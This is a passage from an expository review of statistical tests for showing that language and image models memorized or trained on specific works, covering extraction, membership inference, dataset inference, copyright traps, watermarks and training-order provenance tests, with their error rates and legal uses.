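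The outputs of the seven generators in the second row were slightly closer to their training pictures on average, so they did depend on those pictures, and the seven results were not errors in the statistical sense. But the outputs were not copies, so an investigator who wants evidence of copying needs a score that responds only to near-duplicates. Such a score is also more sensitive to rare copying. When Majhi and Bagchi inserted ten copies among the 500 outputs of a generator that made none, the near-duplicate count detected them in all five trials, while the nearest-picture score needed about 50 copies to detect copying.

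The perfect result in the last row is partly built in, because the same distance was used to define a copy and to count near-duplicates. The overlap score flagged one generator, which is unsurprising because a test at the 5% level should flag about one in 24 by chance.

### Testing individual images

A model's output can resemble a training picture more than it resembles random pictures even if the model has not memorized that picture, because the caption describes it. Majhi and Bagchi used 61 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reportedly reproduces when given certain captions, along with 2,365 control pictures that the model had not memorized. When they tested whether the outputs for each control caption resembled its original picture more than random pictures, the test produced 596 false discoveries. For example, an output for a caption about a red leather sofa will look more like the original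 photograph of a red sofa than like a photograph of a dog, whether or not the model has memorized the original.

The better comparison measures how closely outputs for control captions resemble the controls' own pictures. With 300 such captions and 12 outputs for each, the audit certified 36 of the 61 images as memorized at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that the expected share of certified images that are not memorized is at most 5%. As a check, the researchers treated 61 randomly chosen controls as suspects and calibrated the test on the other 239. Over 20,000 such splits, the test certified one or more of the 61 controls only 0.01% of the time.

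The model may also have copied some of the 25 images left out. The audit used the median similarity across a caption's outputs, so it could miss an image that the model copies only occasionally. When Majhi and Bagchi used the most similar output instead, and did the same for the controls, they certified about 46 images.

Of 1,576 Stable Diffusion 2 outputs, 1,184 closely matched some picture on a list of suspected sources, but only 40 matched the picture originally paired with the caption. Many of the pictures were flooring advertisements, including 65 versions of one room with different floors. The model had learned the shared layout, so naming the caption's original picture as the source would usually have been wrong.

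### Contaminated and mismatched controls

A text published after a model's training ended may still contain older passages that the model saw in training. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and ten of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls. Removing all 12 raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate. Such contamination makes the test miss memorization but doesn't lead to false claims of memorization.

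Contamination matters even more for the books, because a single passage sets the threshold. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which would have raised the threshold far too high. The researchers were careful to remove a quotation only after finding its earlier source online, and a person checked each one. But they looked for quotations only among the high-scoring passages, so each removal could only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. In a lawsuit, an expert could abuse this by removing passages that were predictable but not quoted, so the other side should be able to inspect the list of removed passages.

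Mismatched controls can also produce too many false positives. This happens when the controls are harder to predict than the passage would be if it were unseen, which makes the threshold too low. For example, Wikipedia entries from 2024 used as controls may describe people and events absent from the model's training data. Tests for whether a text was in the training data have the same problem.

Some authors, such as Arthur Conan Doyle, have no new work to use as a control, and the existing Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other unseen mysteries or a wide range of English prose instead, and disclosing this when reporting the result. As an illustration, they apply the highest of their four book thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every book. Roughly matched controls are good enough for a long passage with a probability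 of 10⁻³, which is 18 orders of magnitude above that threshold, but not for a passage just above it, because Conan Doyle's style might be more predictable than that of the controls.

### Testing many passages or prompts

The conformal test limits the chance of a false claim about a single passage. If an expert tests 5,000 passages that the model never saw in training, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test will wrongly flag five as memorized on average. A judge who saw only those five might think each was a one-in-a-thousand event.

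The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of passages tested, but it requires many controls. With 5,000 controls, an expert could test at most 250 passages while keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5%. Keeping that chance below 0.1% for 5,000 passages would take about five million controls.

A less demanding approach is to limit the expected share of false claims, as Majhi and Bagchi did for images with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the first with 5%/61, the second with 2 × 5%/61, and so on. It then selects every image up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. This also requires enough controls, which was one reason for using 300. With only 61, the lowest possible p-value is 1/62, so the procedure can't select any images unless it selects at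 least 20.

Trying many prompts creates the same problem. An expert who keeps the best result from a million prompts should give each control a million prompts too. The millions of prompts in the authors' suit against OpenAI hardly weaken the evidence from a match of 1,899 words, but that many attempts could greatly weaken the evidence from a match of 15 or 20.

### What a failed test leaves open

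A prompt may fail to bring out some or all of a text that a model has memorized. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced the first 25 digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and the first 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

Researchers generally accept such misses to keep false positives rare, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes. Their extraction rates are therefore closer to minimums than to estimates of everything a model has memorized. One way of prompting Llama 3.1 found almost no sign that it had memorized *Killer Instinct*, but a defendant could not fairly present that result as proof that the model had memorized none of the book.

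## Membership inference and why its error rate is hard to know

A model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it, so extraction misses many texts that were in the training data. Membership inference tests whether an item was in the training data without requiring the model to output it, usually by using the probabilities that the model gives the item. Researchers developed these tests to study privacy, which is why they call them attacks. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who could show that a person's record was in the training data would learn that the person had the disease.

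Training lowers a model's loss on the items it trains on, and membership inference tests rely on this effect. The simplest test classifies every item with a loss below a single threshold as a member of the training data. But an item may have a low loss only because it is easy to predict, and a strange poem can have a high loss even after the model has trained on it once.

### Why accuracy misleads

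In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a single loss threshold on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They kept the other half as non-members. The test was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it labelled as members with the most confidence, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it was always right in labelling them non-members. The test could therefore rule out some pictures, but it could not reliably identify those used in training.

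Accuracy averages over all items, so it doesn't show whether a test can identify any of them reliably. Carlini and colleagues compare a test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest with a test that is right 50.05% of the time on every item. The two are equally accurate, but only the first could support an accusation. They recommend reporting how many members a test identifies at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the single-threshold test identified no members.

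Many studies instead report the AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC has the same weakness as accuracy, since it also averages over thresholds that nobody would use in an accusation.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own test, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, allows for how hard each item is to predict. It has four steps:

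1. Train many models similar to the target model on random samples of similar data, half of them with the item and half without it. These are called reference models.
2. Record each reference model's confidence *p* in the correct answer for the item, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the item and another to the models trained without it.
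4. Convert the target model's confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target model's confidence is 92.4% for each of two pictures, and that all the bell curves have a standard deviation of 1:

| | Typical confidence without the picture | Typical confidence with it | Likelihood ratio |
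|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual picture | 50% | 88.1% | about 20 |
| Easy picture | 91.7% | 93.1% | 1 |

A single threshold would treat the two pictures alike, but LiRA gives strong evidence that the unusual picture was in the training data and no evidence about whether the easy one was.

Researchers measure counterfactual memorization, the effect of training on an item, with the same kind of models that LiRA uses. LiRA instead infers from that effect whether another model was trained on the item.

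At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in CIFAR-10, while the best earlier attack found 2.2%. On a small language model trained on each of its sentences 20 times, LiRA found only 1.4%. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the item and calculates how unusual the target model's confidence would be among them. It found at most 20% fewer members than the full version.

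### Min-K%

Outsiders can't train hundreds of copies of a large language model. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Min-K%, which needs only the finished model's probabilities. They assumed that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score is

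Min-K%(x) = average of log p(token | preceding tokens), over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities.

"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" found that k = 20 worked best, so the score averages the log probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens, which is two tokens in a ten-token sentence. If the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, their logarithms are −3.0 and −3.9, and the score is about −3.5. If the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0005, the score is about −7.3. A score closer to zero counts as evidence of membership. Leaving out the other eight tokens prevents a run of predictable words from making an unseen sentence look familiar.

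Min-K%++, a successor to Min-K%, compares each token's probability with those of the other tokens the model could have chosen. *Gap-K%* (2026) still lists both among the state-of-the-art methods.

To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues needed texts that the models had certainly not trained on, so they used new ones. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, uses 394 Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 as members and 394 created after the start of 2023 as non-members. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss.

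Shi and colleagues then applied the test to GPT-3. They set a threshold using 50 books ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 books first published in 2023, then tested 100 excerpts from each of 100 other copyrighted books. For nearly 90 of these books, the test classified more than half the excerpts as training data. They called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had been trained on those books.

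### Tests that detected dates

The members and non-members in WikiMIA also differ in age. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters by building tests that don't use the model at all. One test classifies a text as a member if it contains no date later than 2022. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this test identified 52.3% of the members in WikiMIA, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. A simple classifier based only on which words occurred in each text identified 94.7%.

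Das and colleagues beat the best published results on all eight benchmarks they examined, including the books used to set the threshold for GPT-3. Their word classifier reached an AUC of 0.914 on those books, compared with 0.88 for Min-K%.

Choosing texts closer together in time reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. One benchmark consists of papers posted in February 2023, just before a model's training data ended, and papers posted in March. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention "GPT-4" or a file name for a conference with a deadline that month. Das and colleagues used telltale words to identify 2.7% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly more than the 2.5% identified by the best attack with access to the model.

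An attack that does worse than a blind test may still have learned something from the model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It replaced the old Wikipedia pages in WikiMIA with other old Wikipedia text that the models had not trained on, so none of the texts were members. Min-K% still separated the old text from the new with an AUC of 0.7, about the same as before. A threshold set by comparing old and new text could therefore wrongly identify any sufficiently old text as training data.

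Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the difference in dates. They used the Pythia models, whose public training collection, the Pile, includes a held-out portion from the same sources. Five attacks did little better than guessing. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUCs on Wikipedia text were:

| Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onward |
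|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss compared with that of another model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

GitHub code was the one exception, with AUCs of up to about 0.7. Even there, the two groups may have differed. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.79 on GitHub code for a baseline that ignored the model, almost as high as the 0.81 for loss. At a stricter threshold, though, the baseline found no members and loss found 37%, so a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the whole result.

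Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. First, developers usually train large models on most of their data only about once, which leaves little trace of any one text. Second, non-members share much of their wording with members, which makes the two hard to tell apart. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in a held-out Wikipedia text also occurred somewhere in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in a held-out GitHub text.

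### Stronger attacks and recent results

These studies used weak attacks that avoid training reference models, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to one billion parameters and running LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection of web pages.

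LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC never reached 0.7 under ordinary training, in which each page was used once. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model. Training one model on its data ten times raised the AUC from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. For many texts, LiRA's verdict could change with the random order of the training data.

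Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members of one model's training data, 287 were non-members. There were about seven million non-members, so the false-positive rate at that threshold was only about 0.004%. But the true-positive rate was only 2.5 times as high, so each positive result is weak evidence of membership.

More recent work has done little to change this for ordinary training data. The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026) matches members and non-members on three characteristics and removes non-members that overlap with the training data. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical texts were much easier to detect than any other kind of data.

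Fine-tuning data is far easier to detect than pretraining data, probably because developers usually fine-tune on a small collection and repeat it. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, check whether a model gives the correct token a raised probability even when it predicts the wrong one. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this method found 66.3% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, up from 17.5% for the previous best method. A positive result was therefore about 66 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. That likelihood ratio would be useful evidence if it held for the model in dispute, but the researchers could measure it only because they knew what their own model had trained on.

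### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no improvement in the attacks would solve this problem for commercial models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Someone who claims that a model trained on a text must show that the test behind the claim has a low false-positive rate.
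2. That rate is the chance that the test would give a positive result for a model trained in the usual way but without the text.
3. Outsiders cannot obtain such models. They don't know the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining a large model would be too expensive even if they did.
4. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the rate by running the test on other texts, and these comparisons are biased.

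In symbols, the rate in the second premise is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f drawn from Train(D₀).

Here x is the text, D₀ is the training data without x, f is a model trained on D₀, T is the test's score, and S is the range of scores that count as positive. The text stays fixed while the model varies, unlike when an expert runs the test on a thousand other texts using a single model.

A test's false-positive rate on the text in dispute can differ greatly from its rate on other unseen texts. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of all models have a loss of 0 by luck, without having trained on it, while every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero, but it would be 50% for the text in dispute.

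Zhang and colleagues accept a way to bound the error rate of membership inference. If the owner chose the text at random from N equally eligible alternatives, and the model doesn't depend on that choice, the chance that the chosen text ranks among the top k is at most k/N. This method uses the same reasoning as the conformal test for extraction and requires no retraining. Randomly generated canaries satisfy the random-choice condition, but an ordinary article doesn't, because nobody chose it at random from a set of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of long passages as evidence.

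One common substitute for random choice is to compare training texts with texts published after the model's training, but the two groups differ in date and topic. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after the end of training. These are more alike, but comparing them reveals nothing about older work. This comparison may also miss real training use, since a developer whose data officially ends in April 2023 might have copied a newspaper's website in 2022, and that copy would lack the articles published just before the cutoff. The official date may also be wrong. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that some of its training data may be later than the stated cutoff.

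The argument succeeds if "prove" means establishing a guaranteed error rate for an ordinary text. Some comparisons with other texts are still useful, because a small bias matters little when the effect is very large, as with a long verbatim match. In membership inference, however, the effects are about as small as the biases. In the benchmark of February and March papers, a few changes in vocabulary were enough to match the best attack's performance.

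### Dataset inference

One response is to test a whole collection of texts instead of a single one. In Maini and colleagues' dataset inference, an author supplies published texts that the developer may have used, along with comparable unpublished texts, such as drafts. A neutral arbiter, who can obtain the model's losses, splits each group in half. The arbiter calculates many membership scores for the first halves and fits a simple formula that gives more weight to the scores that best separate published from unpublished texts. The arbiter then applies the formula to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the two groups' average results still differ.

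Averaging over many texts makes a weak signal visible. Suppose members score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average (an AUC of about 0.53). With 500 texts in each group, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 in each group, it would be 5 standard errors.

On the Pythia models, Maini and colleagues distinguished training text from held-out text in every part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. When they compared two groups of held-out text, the p-values were always above 0.5. They needed about 1,000 texts to reach a verdict. The results are encouraging, but a cutoff of 0.1 would allow a false accusation in one case out of ten, too many for a court to rely on the test alone.

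Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, also found that groups of texts are more informative than single ones. They gave models the beginnings of training passages and counted the token edits needed to turn each output into the true continuation. Passages that needed more edits tended to have more varied vocabulary. The correlation was about 0.6 for single passages but above 0.9 when they pooled passages with the same number of edits. They used this pattern to tell training data from test data.

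Dataset inference assumes that the published and unpublished texts would have had the same scores if the model had trained on neither. Zhang and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, which could make it easier to predict. If that raised its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, 5,000 texts would produce a difference of 5 standard errors even if the model had trained on neither. Using more texts would not remove this bias, because it reduces only chance error.

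The false-positive rate is also hard to measure because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from its training data. The model would still give the published text a higher probability than a version with "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. To measure the false-positive rate properly, someone would have to rewrite all those pages with the alternative name and retrain the model.

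This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people quote or discuss an obscure technical manual, so its publication probably changes little else in the training data. But even an obscure work may have no suitable texts to compare it with. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that whoever produced the disputed collection may no longer be available to produce more.

### Controlling the share of false accusations

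Another approach is to accept that any single verdict may be wrong and limit the expected share of wrong accusations in a list, as Majhi and Bagchi did for memorized images. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to add this limit to existing attacks. The procedure calculates p-values from the scores of known non-members, much as the conformal test does, then adjusts the p-values because they all depend on the same non-members.

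This deals with the problem of testing thousands of items at once, but it doesn't answer Zhang's argument, because it assumes that the investigator has other data from the same distribution as the training data. Zhao and colleagues consider this reasonable because so much data is public. That may be true for image classifiers, their main setting. But when a chatbot's training data is secret, getting such data is the main difficulty, and a guarantee calculated from newer articles could fail completely for older ones.

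A court could also order the developer to reveal its training data. Experts could then search the data for the work instead of using membership inference.

### Close neighbours of training items

A low false-positive rate can also mislead when the average non-member differs greatly from the disputed item. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial over the secret use of private pictures. An auditor gives the judge a list of pictures that the company's model supposedly trained on, along with evidence that the attack rarely errs. The company responds with new pictures that closely resemble those on the list and that everyone agrees were not in the training data. If the attack flags many of these as training data too, the judge dismisses the case.

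Rezaei and Liu searched a second public collection for close neighbours of the CIFAR-10 pictures that membership inference attacks had most confidently identified as training data. For one small classifier, LiRA's false-positive rate was 0.034% on ordinary non-members and 1.1% on the neighbours, about 32 times as high. The rate for another attack, which adjusts for each picture's difficulty, rose from 0.003% to more than 5%, over 1,800 times as high. They conclude that the attacks can detect a memorized kind of picture but cannot reliably identify which picture of that kind the model trained on.

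The ratios are more striking than the error rates themselves. At a 5% error rate, the attack still cleared about 19 of every 20 neighbours. But someone accused of using one photograph from a long series could expect about one false alarm for every 20 similar photographs they had not used. Rezaei and Liu also raised the error rate with artificial neighbours, including pictures altered slightly so that the model would process them like training pictures. These are less relevant to most disputes, which would not concern pictures made for an experiment.

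Firearms examination has a similar problem. Examiners who had to match ammunition to one of several guns made false matches 0.02% of the time when the right gun was always among the choices. In a similar study where it could be missing, the rate was 1.5%. DNA analysts calculate the chance of a coincidental match for the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. A membership test on a wire story should likewise be checked on other versions of the same story, not just on random news.

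Duan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite error. They replaced a single token in training texts with a random one and ran an attack at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. The attack flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts, although they were almost identical to what the model had trained on. This result is compatible with the retraining experiment on news articles, where the near-duplicates that caused false reports were natural variants of a story. Such variants read normally, while a random token is usually out of place and raises the loss.

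### From membership to derivation

Showing that a work was in the training data may be enough to support a complaint about the training itself, but not a complaint about an output. Hayes and colleagues took the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly placed among its top 1,000 and tested how easily the model would produce the next 50 tokens of each when given the first 50. Even the easiest text would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how easily LiRA could detect a text and how easily the text could be extracted.

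A correct finding of membership can support a false attribution. A perfect test would show that Llama 3.1 was trained on Ta-Nehisi Coates's book, and an investigator could wrongly take that as confirmation that the Obama quotation came from the book.

People also infer that a model trained on a text from outputs it could have produced without that text. Zhang and colleagues mention authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence that it had trained on them. A model could write such a summary after training on a book's Wikipedia page and none of the book itself.

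## Marked and randomized training data

Membership inference has no known error rate, but owners can get around this by planting a mark in a work before they publish it. Long before language models, mapmakers invented streets and towns, and dictionary editors made up names, as Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) recount in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. Anyone who copied the whole work would copy the inventions too.

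The 1991 US Supreme Court case *Feist v. Rural* involved fictitious entries in a telephone directory. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, published a directory of its customers, and Feist compiled one for a larger area. Of Feist's 46,878 listings, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had inserted to detect copying. Like other shared errors, these entries were strong evidence that Feist had in fact copied. Feist still won, because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and an alphabetical list of them was not original enough for copyright.

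A language model could train on a directory without ever printing its fictitious listings. The directory's owner may therefore have to check whether the model assigns those listings a raised probability, and needs to know how often that would happen by chance.

### Why a random choice gives an exact error rate

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of letters and digits, picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages. It later ranks all 1,000 strings by the probability a model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the hidden string, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it ranks first.

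If a model doesn't depend on which string the newspaper chose, the published string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, as in the conformal test. Here the newspaper's own draw guarantees this, however the model orders the strings. If the newspaper counts any of the top ten places as a detection, the false-positive rate is 1%.

The argument has three conditions:

- **The choice must be genuinely random.** An editor who picks a string that looks natural may pick one that models also find easy to predict.
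- **The owner must record the choice, the alternatives and the planned test beforehand,** for example by depositing them with a third party. Otherwise the owner could publish ten strings and later mention only the one that ranked highest.
- **The alternatives must stay unpublished.** A model that trained on them too might rank them as highly as the published string, and the test would miss real use.

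The published string should also be one that nobody will repeat elsewhere, because a model could learn it from a copy on another site without training on the newspaper's own pages. Zhang and colleagues recommend meaningless text that only a web crawler is likely to read.

### How many repetitions detection takes

The guarantee limits false accusations, but it doesn't ensure that the test will detect real use. Meeus and colleagues measured detection with copyright traps, strings that they inserted repeatedly into public-domain books. Their partners then trained CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. Ordinary membership inference barely beat guessing on unmarked books in the same data, with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. For the traps, the strongest test compared CroissantLLM's loss on a string with Llama 2's, and its AUCs were:

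| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Meeus and colleagues call the best of these results reliable detection, which seems generous. At an AUC of 0.748, about 250 of the newspaper's 1,000 strings would on average rank above the published one. A thousand copies of a 100-token string also add 100,000 tokens, about the average length of the books in the collection. Novelists could hardly accept that much added text, though a news site could hide the copies across thousands of pages. Unusual strings worked better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for the least predictable traps and 0.65 for the most predictable.

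*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a test in which the data owner adds the same random string to every document in a collection. The test compares that string with alternatives generated by the same random procedure, and the owner can generate as many as needed. In small models, marking more than about 200 documents brought little further benefit. Lengthening the string kept helping, because the average loss on a longer string varies less by chance. Detection was harder with more training data and easier with larger models.

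Wei and colleagues could not plant strings in the data of a very large model, so they used hashes that were already there, in posts on programming forums. Hashes are random-looking codes that a computer calculates from a file. The researchers compared the loss of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on common hashes with its loss on random codes of the same length. They estimate that detection is robust once a hash has occurred about 90 times, at a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. Some long hashes were easy to detect after far fewer occurrences, in one case only 12. Two others occurred often but gave weak results because most of their occurrences were in a single document, so an owner should spread a mark over many documents.

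### Publishing one of two versions

An owner can also make many small random choices instead of one, so that many weak signals can add up to strong evidence, as in dataset inference. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, create two slightly different versions of every item, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other secret. They then check which version a membership inference test scores higher. If the model trained on none of 1,000 published items, the published version should score higher about 500 times, and the chance of it scoring higher 550 times or more is less than one in 1,000.

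To try this on text, they fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 10,000 short texts. For 1,000 of these, they had written two paraphrases and published one. They limited false detections to 5%. On each of three datasets, the method detected the marked texts in all 20 trials after one pass through the data, and in none before fine-tuning. They didn't test pretraining, which would have cost far too much.

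The method loses power when the marked items are a tiny part of the data. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) retested it on image classifiers and found that the detection rate was 100% when 1% of the training data was marked, but 20% when 0.1% was. If the owner could see only the model's predicted label, the rate at 0.1% fell to 5%, which is no better than the false-detection rate allowed in the original experiments.

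Code suits this approach well because the same program can be written in many ways. *RepoMark* (2025) creates several equivalent versions of each file, for example by renaming a variable from "inv" to "patch", and publishes one at random. It then ranks the model's loss on each published version against its losses on the unpublished versions of the same file, and adds up the ranks across files.

The statistical test has to reflect the random choices that the owner made. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) found that the test in STAMP, a method from 2025, does not. STAMP publishes one rewording of a dataset, keeps several others private, and compares a model's predictions on them item by item. But one secret key determines the published wording of every item. If that key happens to produce slightly more predictable text, all the items shift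 together, yet the test counts each as separate evidence. On models that had not trained on the data, the false-positive rate reached 15.8% instead of the intended 5%. With one public version and eight private ones, a single random choice cannot support a false-positive rate below one in nine.

### Detecting a mark from output alone

Most of these tests need the model's probabilities, which many chatbot companies don't provide. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang designed a mark that an outsider can detect from generated text. They drew 250 random pairs of fairly common words and had GPT-5 edit a set of exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. For example, GPT-5 added "found" and "scientists" to a question about the Moon's orbit. After fine-tuning a model on the edited questions, they had it write 20,000 new ones and checked whether the secret pairs occurred together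 more often than pairs they hadn't drawn.

The test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% false-positive rate. The typical result was still significant for all four models when marked questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning data, but only for the two larger models at 0.7%. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang tested only fine-tuning, with three passes through the data, so a mark that appeared once in pretraining might well be too weak to detect.

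### Deduplication, filtering and paraphrase

Repeating a string makes it easier for a model to memorize, but also easier for a developer to find and delete. Meeus and colleagues point out that most developers remove duplicates of whole documents, which leaves the string in place if the documents containing it differ. Searching for repeated passages would catch it. This takes a lot of computation, but OpenAI says it already looks for repeated phrases in its training data. Owners can respond by varying the copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes planting a reference string along with altered copies, then testing the model on the reference string.

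The traps passed the quality filters that Meeus and colleagues considered, including one that removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. A stricter filter might remove them, probably starting with the least predictable traps, which are the easiest to detect in a model. Wei and colleagues also tested a mark that replaces ordinary letters with similar-looking Unicode characters, which human readers can't see. A developer could undo it by converting the characters back. Marks made of ordinary words are harder to filter out. *LexiMark* (2025), for instance, replaces a sentence's least predictable words with even less predictable synonyms.

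Paraphrasing is a more serious threat. The word-pair mark usually remained detectable after 20% to 30% of the text was randomly deleted or replaced with synonyms, but its designers accept that thorough rewriting can erase any statistical mark. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing, for canaries that influence the topic as well as the wording. However, it bases the strength of its canaries on earlier membership inference studies, which is weaker evidence than planting them in a model's training data and measuring the result.

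A developer can also change the training itself. In experiments by Huang, Gong and Reiter, adding enough noise during training reduced detection to 2 of 20 trials when the owner saw only labels, but it cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 64%. They concluded that a developer could not escape detection without damaging the model. Zonghao Huang's 2026 thesis, *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, weakened that conclusion by presenting AcidWash, a way of cleaning marked data that reduces detection while keeping the model useful.

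### The training-order test

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order of the examples is random even when nobody has planted a marker. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this random order to test whether one model derives from another.

The test works because models partly forget what they have learned. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, shows that when researchers inserted a text once into the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then drifted up to between 2.50 and 2.55. At the end of training, texts from late in the run therefore tend to have slightly higher probabilities than if they had come early.

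Suppose a developer suspects that a company's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. The test has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of the original training texts and note each one's position in the training order.
2. Obtain the probability that the suspect model gives each text, and divide it by the probability from an unrelated model to allow for how predictable the text is.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these ratios and the positions.
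4. Work out how often a random reshuffling of the positions would give a correlation at least as high. This is the p-value.

If the suspect model has no connection with the training run, every order is equally likely, so the p-value is exact. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts they can be clearly distinguished from chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

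The test is far less sensitive when the developer has only text that the suspect model wrote. One version checks whether the text shares more phrases with later parts of the training data than with earlier parts. For text from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens and 0.025 with 1.28 million, so this version needs far more text than a few social media posts. Another version makes copies of the original model by repeating the last part of its training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the original gives the text a higher probability than the copies do. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and only 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was about 0.001, but it varied widely between samples. In smaller experiments, this version failed after fairly modest fine-tuning.

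A positive result shows that a model depends on a particular order of training data. This doesn't necessarily identify the training run, because a new model trained from scratch on the same published order could also test positive. It also doesn't identify a document, because the correlation comes from thousands of texts together and is far too weak to implicate any one of them. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that one Pythia model, supposedly trained on deduplicated data, instead matched the order of the original data with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, so its documentation was apparently wrong.

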